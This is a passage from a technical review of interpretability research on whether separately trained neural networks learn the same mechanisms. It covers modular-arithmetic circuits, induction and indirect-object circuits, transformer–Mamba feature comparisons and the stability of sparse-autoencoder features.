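The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock score. The first causes trouble when the two inputs lie opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre itself, which has no angle to double. At frequency 1 on the clock face, this happens whenever the inputs differ by 6. For example, 8 + 2 should give 10 and 9 + 3 should give 0, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

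A second frequency can solve this when *n* is odd. Modulo 59, two numbers that differ by 29 are nearly opposite at frequency 1, and their midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre. At frequency 2 the same numbers almost coincide, so the distance is close to 1. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of pairs right, and with three it got 91.4%. (For *n* = 12, extra frequencies would not be enough. Odd frequencies also put 8 and 2 opposite each other, and even frequencies put 10 and 4 at the same point, so they cannot tell which is the answer.)

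When a single circle was isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in this network's outputs and the Clock formula for 75%. Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, and found that networks switched sharply between the two methods. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others did not arrange the numbers in a circle. If these descriptions are right, a small change in architecture can change the method a network learns from the same data, which is a clear counterexample to strong universality.

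In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the network doubles the angle. Earlier papers had confirmed the doubling only by trying every input. Each neuron in effect computes the area of a narrow rectangle under a curve, and the sum of these areas approximates an integral whose value depends on the doubled angle. They confirmed this in another 150 transformers. They also found that neurons carry a weaker secondary frequency, twice their main one, which compensates for pairs of inputs that are nearly opposite. As a result, the network's outputs look more like the Clock's than the Pizza formula predicts, so outputs alone are a poor guide to which method a network uses.

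### Coset circuits

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) also studied networks that combine rearrangements, but described them quite differently from Chughtai and colleagues. They used cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided. Modulo 12, the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11 form one coset because they all leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Among rearrangements of five objects, one coset contains every rearrangement that moves the first object to third place.

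In a coset circuit, the contributions each neuron receives from the two inputs cancel when the correct answer is in the neuron's block. Otherwise, the neuron activates and raises the scores of answers outside the block. Together, many neurons with different blocks can eliminate every answer but one.

Two groups had studied the same kind of network on the same task and published different explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested both by trying to turn them into proofs. They reasoned that a computer should be able to use a good explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. With the coset explanation, the guaranteed minimum was 0% for every network, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the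 matrix explanation either.

Every network had the properties that both groups had reported, but each group's explanation described individual neurons correctly without showing how they fit together. Wu and colleagues found that the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors, and that the network has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. With this explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It also explains why networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another four-by-four set, which had been a puzzle in the earlier work. The first set needs as few as 25 neurons, while the second needs at least 100.

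The new explanation also gave a guarantee of 0% for about half the networks, and many of these turned out not to fit it. A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. But the experiments that Stander and colleagues offered for the coset explanation are also weak evidence, because when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the explanation could not fit, the results still seemed to support it.

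### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

Wu and colleagues reconciled two explanations by adding detail. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a single description general enough to cover Clock, Pizza and coset circuits.

They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem modulo *n* into smaller ones when *n* is a product of numbers with no common factor. Since 12 = 3 × 4, the remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 11. For example, to compute 8 + 6 modulo 12, note that 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. The numbers from 0 to 11 with that remainder are 2, 5, 8 and 11 for division by 3, and 2, 6 and 10 for division by 4. Only 2 is on both lists, so it is the answer. Each list is a coset,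 so this method amounts to intersecting cosets.

But 59 and 113 are prime, so they cannot be split up this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets, runs of numbers that lie next to one another on a circle. Modulo 59, for example, each step at frequency 20 is about 122°, so three steps make a full turn plus 6°, and 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 end up side by side. A neuron that responds most strongly to an answer of 9 responds almost as strongly to 6 and 12. If it is active over half the circle, the numbers below 26 that activate it are exactly the multiples of 3. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the correct answer is the one that scores well on every circle.

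A network needs only a few circles to do this. The correct answer gets the full score at every frequency, while a wrong answer gets the cosine of what is effectively a random angle. Each extra frequency makes a wrong answer much less likely to score well at all of them, so the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Suppose the correct answer must beat every wrong answer by at least a tenth of its own score. According to the paper's formula, four randomly chosen frequencies achieve this at least half the time for *n* = 113, as do six for *n* = 1,130.

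McCracken and colleagues trained ordinary feed-forward networks and both of Zhong's architectures, with up to four layers and many values of the modulus *n*. The number of frequencies grew roughly with log *n*. In the feed-forward networks, they could replace every neuron with simple waves and keep 100% accuracy, but the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. When *n* was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact cosets.

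### Shared structure and lost detail

These results make the common description more than a loose analogy, because it led to a testable prediction about the number of frequencies. One known exception is networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding (the learned list of values that usually represents each input). These networks receive each number as a separate on/off input and use all of the roughly *n*/2 possible frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or a trained embedding reduces this to a handful, but they do not know why.

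The description also gains some of its generality by not specifying which frequencies a network will use or how it combines its two inputs. These details affect how the network responds to interventions. After Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero for inputs that differed by certain amounts, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs. A researcher who knew only that both networks intersect approximate cosets could not have predicted this.

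The extension to rearrangements is less well supported. McCracken and colleagues did not train networks on them. They relied on work by Stander and colleagues, which they believed had refuted the matrix explanation. But Wu and colleagues had found both sets of properties in every network they examined. McCracken and colleagues present universality across all groups as a conjecture and acknowledge that they have not studied the groups in between.

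The same five researchers and two others later argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that one of the omitted details does not differ after all. They downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons by frequency, and plotted the total input to each group for every pair of numbers. Both networks produced the same filled disc, which results from adding two points on a circle. The neurons in the Clock network were also most active when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered a sign of Pizza. The pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

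This is stronger evidence of universality than the earlier paper's, because it identifies a specific structure that both architectures share. It conflicts with Zhong's measurements, but those were of the outputs and how they respond to small changes in the inputs, while the disc appears in the first layer of neurons. Yip and colleagues had already shown that a network can average its inputs and still produce outputs that resemble the Clock's, which may explain part of the disagreement.

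A fourth architecture, which received its two inputs side by side instead of added together, kept both positions on the circle. Representing both takes four numbers instead of two. The set of all such pairs forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the torus and the disc as the same class of structure because the disc is a linear projection of the torus, as a shadow is of an object. They suggest that universality might mean that every network learns either one shared shape or a projection of it. By itself that would be a weak claim, because the circle for the first input alone is also a projection of the torus, and no network could compute the sum from it. The finding that three architectures learn the same disc is more informative.

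Some apparent differences come from the researchers' tools. Earlier studies found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number used every frequency, which suggested a different and messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, attributes this result to a frequency analysis designed for addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every number except 0 is a power of 3: 3¹ = 3, 3³ = 6 and 3⁴ = 4. To multiply 6 by 4, add the exponents to get 3⁷, which equals 3¹, or 3, because the powers repeat every six steps. When the researchers analysed the networks in terms of exponents, they found a few clear frequencies, as with addition, and concluded that the networks turn multiplication into addition.

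The circle itself is the best-supported common feature. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in support of it and calls it a robust regularity of networks trained on modular addition, although Zhong and colleagues found exceptions.

### Periods of 2, 5 and 10 in language models

Language models learn about numbers from ordinary text, without being told to use modular arithmetic. They read text in pieces called tokens. In the Llama 3 models, each whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token with its own embedding. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, took these embeddings in numerical order and looked for repeating patterns using a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each period is present.

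Every system examined had clear spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that represent words without a large language model. The same spikes appeared without any network, in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

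A spike therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful about remainders. To test for that, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to work out a number's remainder from a weighted sum of the values in its embedding. They scored it with Cohen's κ:

κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

Here *T* is the number of possible remainders, so κ is 0 for guessing and 1 (or 100%) for a perfect result. They trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. For remainders modulo 10, which are the last digits, a transformer reached a κ of 85%, equivalent to about 87% accuracy. An LSTM, an older type of language network, had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer, but its κ was close to 0.

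A simplified version of the example in their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose a model places each number on a line, at its last digit plus *B* times the number formed by its other digits. If *B* is 0.001, then 347 is at 7.034, and all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, where a probe can easily pick them out. If *B* is 1, then 347 is at 7 + 34 = 41 and 338 is at 8 + 33 = 41, so a probe can no longer read the last digit. The spike depends only on the average position of the numbers ending in each digit, and the averages for 7 and 8 are one unit apart in both cases. Whether a probe can read the last digit also depends on how widely the numbers in each group are scattered.

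Fu and colleagues call the shared spikes spectral convergence and the readable remainders geometric convergence. They criticise earlier work, including that of Nanda and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from spikes. This is only partly fair to Nanda and colleagues, who also removed frequencies and measured the effect on accuracy. A probe has limits too, because it shows that an embedding contains information but not that the model uses it. Fu and colleagues do, however, cite studies that found periodic features in the mechanisms language models use for addition.

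### What makes remainders readable

Fu and colleagues changed the training text but kept the transformer the same to find out where the readable structure comes from. The spikes remained after every change, but the probe's results did not always hold.

| Change to the training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77% |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72% |
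| At most one number in each sequence | 45% |
| Context limited to two tokens | 41% |
| Numbers swapped with those of another sequence | 29% |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0% |

The model thus learns remainders both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby, and neither source accounts for the whole result.

Architecture also matters. Two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored between 70% and 80% on the same text. The LSTM failed with both four and twelve layers, so its size was not the problem. Adding residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, improved it. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, had a smaller effect that depended on the architecture. The transformer scored 85% with one optimizer and 72% with another, while Mamba-2 did slightly better with the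 second.

When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on addition alone, what the models learned depended on how the numbers were split into tokens. With operands of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from any carry. A probe could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from all of these models. With operands of up to three digits, every number fits in one token and the task doesn't require remainders. The frequencies then varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probe did no better than chance. With one of the two optimizers, the model learned to add under one seed but never generalised under the other.

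The periods also depend on the number system. In models that learned addition in base 15, probes could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since 10 and 15 can each be split into two factors with no common divisor, while 16 = 2⁴ cannot.

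## Attention circuits in different language models

A probe can find remainders in a language model's embeddings without showing that the model uses them. To learn how a model produces an answer, researchers look for a circuit, and the best-known circuits in language models consist mostly of attention heads. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies information (the value) mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. It adds the result to the current token's running total, which later layers take as input.

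### Induction heads

Suppose a model reads "red kite over red", and each word is one token. The model can predict "kite" by copying what followed "red" the first time. Two heads in different layers are enough:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "kite" attends to the word before it and copies "red". The running total at "kite" now contains both words.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "red" looks for a position that comes just after an earlier "red". The key at "kite" matches, because the previous-token head put "red" there.
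3. The induction head copies "kite" to the current position, which raises its score as the next word.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) distinguishes three ways an earlier head can influence a later one: through the later head's queries, keys or values. Induction works through the keys. It also works for random pairs of words, so the model need not have memorised the pair.

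Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in 2022 and linked their formation to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. They found the heads in transformers of many sizes, though their causal evidence was much stronger for small models than large ones. Trott (2025) reports in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that induction heads also form at roughly similar points in training and at similar relative depths.

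Trott's own experiment covered only previous-token heads. He used four sizes of Pythia, a family of open transformers, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), each trained with nine random seeds. Larger models developed these heads earlier and faster, and their best heads attended to the preceding token more consistently. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test how removing them affects the models.

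### The indirect-object circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. In outline, it works like this:

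1. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first. Previous-token and induction heads detect the repetition by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to suppress "John".
3. Name-mover heads at the last word attend to the other name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Negative name-mover heads partly counteract them.

Tigges and colleagues (2024) later found consistent circuits for the task in Pythia models of different sizes. During training, different heads sometimes took over a step, but the overall method stayed the same. Pythia models share an architecture and training data, so this result only shows the circuit carrying over between fairly similar models.

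In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared three models from different sources, each with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through eight of 64 sub-networks in a layer. Using a method from *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu selected attention heads by where they attend, then replaced their outputs with an average to see how accuracy changed.

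| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model. All three models had heads that attend like name movers and S-inhibition heads in their middle and later layers, but removing the name movers improved Pythia's performance and worsened OLMoE's. Studying only GPT-2 small would have shown which types of head to look for, but not which of them a new model depended on.

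Removing one type of head at a time can also hide a head's role, because other heads may compensate. In Pythia, removing the name movers and S-inhibition heads together cut accuracy to 37.6%, more than removing either type alone, and left the model slightly preferring "John" to "Mary". Accuracy can also miss an effect. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads barely changed its accuracy but reduced the correct name's average lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95.

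Removing OLMo's name movers lowered its score by 17 points in Xu's tests, but removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by about 10 on average, so the drop is weak evidence for the name movers' role. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do the task, because it preferred the right name in only 57% of prompts. That is hard to reconcile with the circuit originally found in that model, or with Rai and colleagues' study, which excluded models without reasonable accuracy but kept GPT-2 small. The studies may have used different prompts or scoring.

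Models can solve this task in more than one way. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits* describes a model that solves it with only two layers and no MLP blocks. Copying a repeated sequence probably allows fewer solutions, which would help explain why induction heads recur more reliably than the larger circuit.

### Comparing numbers in different model families

Models also differ in how they compare two numbers, which is a simpler task than tracking names. In one version of the task, a model reads that something lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17__ and should fill in a number greater than 32. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small relies mainly on two attention heads, while a Pythia model with 160 million parameters uses five heads and some of its MLP blocks.

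*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (ICLR 2026) compared models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen models of different sizes had a highly consistent circuit, in which a few attention heads wrote the signal that the answer depends on. In models from other families, this information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. All the models could do the task, so equal performance is a poor guide to whether two models share a circuit.

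The agreement within Qwen fits what Tigges and colleagues found within Pythia. Models in one family tend to have similar architectures, training data and training methods, so the agreement doesn't show which of these is responsible. Developers also sometimes train a small model on the outputs of a larger one in the same family, in which case the two are not fully independent.

### Transformers and Mamba

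Mamba has no attention heads. It processes text one token at a time and keeps information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state, whereas a transformer can attend to every earlier token directly. If such different architectures learn the same features, it is probably because both are trained to predict the same kind of text.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared a Mamba model of 130 million parameters with a Pythia model of 160 million. Both had trained on the same collection of text, split into tokens in the same way. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of both models. They recorded every feature's activations on a million tokens, then searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia feature:

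score of feature *i* = the highest correlation between *i* and any Mamba feature *j*

With nearly 590,000 candidates to choose from, some correlation will arise by chance, so the researchers added three comparisons.

| Pythia's features compared with | Average score |
|---|---|
| New SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained with another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
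| Random features, equally sparse | Below 0.2 |

Much of the shortfall from 1 comes from the SAEs, which find somewhat different features each time they are trained, even on the same model. Changing the model's seed lowers the average by another 0.08, and also changing the architecture lowers it by only a further 0.04. For over 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia model. Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth.

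The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Features for broader themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples. A low score can therefore mean that a feature is abstract rather than missing from Mamba, so Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

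They then looked for induction in Mamba by replacing parts of its computation with values from an altered text. The state in layer 17 mattered most. In "red kite over red", Mamba combines "red" with "kite" using a convolution, which blends neighbouring tokens, and retrieves the pair when "red" appears again. A transformer performs the same two steps with attention heads.

The timing differs too. A transformer combines the words at "kite", but Mamba writes them into its state one token later, at "over". Wang and colleagues call this "off-by-one" and saw signs of it in the indirect-object task as well, but they do not know why it happens. They compared the two induction circuits only qualitatively.

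### Where the 5% figure comes from

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* that only 5% of features transfer between transformers and Mamba, a state-space model. This seems to contradict the evidence of shared circuits they cite from Wang and colleagues.

The 5% is Mohan and colleagues' own result, from one sentence in an appendix, and the passage does not define "transferable". Their features also differ in kind from those of Wang and colleagues, who used SAEs that expand each layer's 768 activations into 24,576 features, so that each feature has a chance of representing one property. Mohan and colleagues used an SAE that compresses the 768 activations into 230 numbers, which they describe as a compact summary rather than a large dictionary of separate properties. Each number mixes many properties, and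 there is little reason to expect another model to mix them in the same way. Mohan and colleagues also compared Mamba with GPT-2 small, which had trained on different text, so the architecture was not the only difference.

The 5% is therefore poor evidence against shared features. However, the same passage reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between the two models and a functional similarity of only 0.23. These scores have the same weaknesses, but the distinction between activation and function matters because Wang and colleagues matched features by their activations and did not test whether matching features affect the output in the same way.

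At the other extreme, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with features in a small Pythia model. The researchers scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens that activate both by the number that activate at least one. The scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41, so even the best-matched features disagreed on 59% of the tokens that activated either. Nagaraj and colleagues chose 0.35 as the threshold for alignment after seeing this range.

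They did not measure what scores would arise by chance, and chance scores can be high for common features. Two unrelated features that are each active on 55% of tokens would score about 0.38. Most SAE features should be much rarer than that, but without a baseline nobody can tell whether 0.35 is a good match. The study by Wang and colleagues is the most reliable of the three because its comparisons separate the effect of architecture from the effects of chance, seeds and the SAEs themselves.

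### Is a circuit stable within one model?

All these comparisons assume that each model has one circuit for a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition and the indirect-object task, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much each unit contributed to the answer and took the top 10% as that example's circuit, *C*ᵢ. The task's circuit, *S*, contained every unit that appeared in at least half of these. They then measured reuse:

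reuse = average over examples of (units in both *S* and *C*ᵢ) / (units in *C*ᵢ)

Median reuse was 89% or 78% for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks), depending on which of two methods was used to estimate importance. For single neurons within the MLP blocks, it was about 4% with both methods.

High reuse of components is less impressive than it sounds, because a small model's circuits can include most of its MLP blocks whatever the task. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks. A circuit made of the top 10% has about 23 components, and with one of the methods, MLP blocks made up more than 93% of the task circuits in the Gemma models. With the same method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, averaged over all models and tasks.

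Circuits made of neurons, by contrast, were specific to a task but inconsistent across examples. Removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's, but few of the same neurons recurred from example to example. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features are not both consistent and specific either. They also followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through training. Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, so a circuit found early in training may describe the finished model less well.

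Rai and colleagues asked whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by using three names instead of two, or the passive voice instead of the active. For each variant they found a circuit, switched off the rest of the model, and measured how much of the model's original preference for the correct answer remained. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer to another variant if it did worse there than that variant's own circuit by more than the measurement noise.

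| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which item is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Induction was again the most stable, in GPT-2 small and in two models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. But in GPT-2 small, where researchers first found the indirect-object circuit, none of the seven pairs of indirect-object variants transferred in both directions. Transfer in only one direction may just mean that the harder variant needs everything the easier one needs and more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for what people consider one task.

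A circuit can pass the usual test on a whole dataset even if it combines two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition with the box task, they got a single circuit that preserved 92% of the model's preference on addition and 70% on the box task. The circuit for addition alone failed completely on the box task.

Researchers can mistake two descriptions of one mechanism for two mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using sequences of rarer or more common tokens. The circuits had different connections, even when repeated searches used equally common tokens. But circuits from the same model generally worked on one another's inputs. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits gave at least 99% of a full circuit's performance.

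Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If a model has two routes to the same result, the search algorithm can discard either, and small differences in the input determine which one it keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the two circuits in those models. The data from Rai and colleagues also suggest that shared connections poorly predict whether circuits transfer both ways. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that did and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

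### What "the same circuit" could mean

By Trott's account, induction heads in different transformers meet four of his five criteria: function (removing them has the same effect), time of formation, relative depth, and relations (their internal structure and their connections to other parts). He knows of no test of the fifth, their place in weight space. Mamba's version does the same job and has a similar structure but no attention heads, so whether it is the same circuit depends on how literally one takes the relational criterion. For the indirect-object task, whether the circuits match in function depends on how many heads one removes. Removing all the heads involved would presumably stop each of Xu's three models from answering correctly, which would count as a match. Removing only the name movers has opposite effects in Pythia and OLMoE, so the name movers do not match.

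The relational criterion also needs a baseline like the one Wang and colleagues used for features. Li and Subramani's two methods often disagreed about which components belong to a task's circuit, even in the same model. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), the overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task averaged 0.23. The overlap between one method's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. If researchers studied two identical models, one with each method, they could easily conclude that the models use different circuits.

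## Neurons, features and geometry in separately trained language models

Researchers can run two models on a large body of ordinary text and compare their activations, whereas circuit studies start from a task. They have compared single neurons, features in sparse dictionaries, and whole layers. The results range from about 1% of neurons matching to near-perfect agreement after a rotation, and much of this range comes from differences in what they compared and how they scored it.

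### The same neurons under different seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. Within each set, the models differed only in their seeds, which gave their neurons the best chance of matching. The researchers' matching rule had four steps:

1. Run all five models on the same 100 million tokens and record how active each neuron is.
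2. For each neuron in the first model, find the neuron in each other model whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
3. Repeat the search, but replace the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons.
4. Subtract the best correlation with a mixture from the best correlation with a neuron, and average the result over the other four models.

The random mixtures contain the same information as the neurons. If a neuron correlates just as well with a mixture as with a single neuron, the other model may well have the same information, but none of its neurons specialises in it. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its average in step 4 was above 0.5. They acknowledge that this threshold has no principled basis.

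In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. About 1.3% also passed in Pythia 160M, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a good match in one model usually had good matches in all the others.

These low figures don't mean that the models share only 1% to 4% of their features. Because one neuron can serve several purposes, two models could represent exactly the same features but distribute them differently among their neurons. The universal neurons were unusual in that most had one clear meaning. They were rarely active, but strongly so when they were. Gurnee and colleagues sorted them into families, including neurons that respond to:

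- one particular word or part of a word (the most common family)
- a letter of the alphabet and words that begin with it, for 18 of the 26 letters
- the previous token, such as one that contains a comma
- position in the text, whatever the words are
- grammar, such as plurals or negation
- a topic, such as medicine or places in Canada

The researchers also used the weights to work out how neurons affect the model's output. Some neurons raise the probability of a related group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium seems to control the model's confidence. When the researchers raised its activation, the model's predictions became less certain, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed.

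The positions of these roles within the network recurred more reliably than the individual neurons did. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise probabilities became more common after the halfway point, and neurons that lower them outnumbered them near the end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. A researcher who had studied one of these models could therefore predict roughly where to find each kind of neuron in another, even though most individual neurons have no counterpart there.

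### Two dictionaries for one model

SAEs should allow a fairer comparison, because they can find features in any direction, not just those that match single neurons. But SAE training involves chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much this matters by training several SAEs on one model. They used the same activations in the same order and varied only the starting weights.

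Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which the SAE uses to detect the feature, and a decoder direction, which it uses to rebuild the activations. Paulo and Belrose compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. An algorithm paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and decoder comparisons, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45°, which is much closer than chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart.

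Two dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them, while two trained on Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the closest feature in the second dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

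This instability limits what SAEs can show about two different models. Two dictionaries, each trained on an identical copy of Llama 3 8B, would probably share only about 30% of their features. A 25% match between two different models would therefore not show that three-quarters of the models' features differ. Dividing 25 by 30 would not show that the models share 83% of their features either, because the features that SAEs find reliably may also be the ones that models are most likely to share.

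Researchers therefore need to measure how well two dictionaries from the same model agree, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared Pythia with Mamba. A feature missing from a model's dictionary may still exist in the model, just as a gene may have a function missing from its Gene Ontology annotations.

### What the unstable features are

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked whether the features that fail to reappear matter. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one dictionary, they calculated

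reappearance rate = (other dictionaries with a decoder direction at a similarity of 0.7 or more) / 95

On average, features reappeared about 75% of the time. About 52% were stable, reappearing at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing 5% of the time or less. These results look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the test did not compare encoder directions and used smaller dictionaries from a different model.

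Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstructed activations and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features. The larger number compensated for unstable features being active less often. Automatic explanations of unstable features often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases, grammar or meaning.

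Unstable features also seem to have a common structure. Suppose a model represents a property as a position on a plane in its activation space. One SAE might describe positions on the plane with three features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another might use 60°, 180° and 300°. Adding positive amounts of the features in either set can reach any point on the plane, so both SAEs capture the same information. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, a similarity of 0.5, so none of the features would count as a match.

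Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the main directions among one dictionary's unstable features also approximated the unstable features in other dictionaries well. Some of this overlap would arise by chance, because the unstable features still spread over about 60% of the layer's dimensions by the researchers' measure. More convincingly, a classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms may explain some of the instability.

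They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable, although automatic explanations of the features could still score well. A feature's reappearance is therefore a better sign that the model has learned something than a plausible explanation of the feature is.

The type of SAE makes a large difference. The SAEs in the table below had about 60 active features per token. Variance explained measures how accurately they reconstruct the activations.

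| How the SAE limits active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Fixed number per token (TopK) | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Several fixed numbers at once (HierarchicalTopK) | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| Learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 88% | 62% | 3% |

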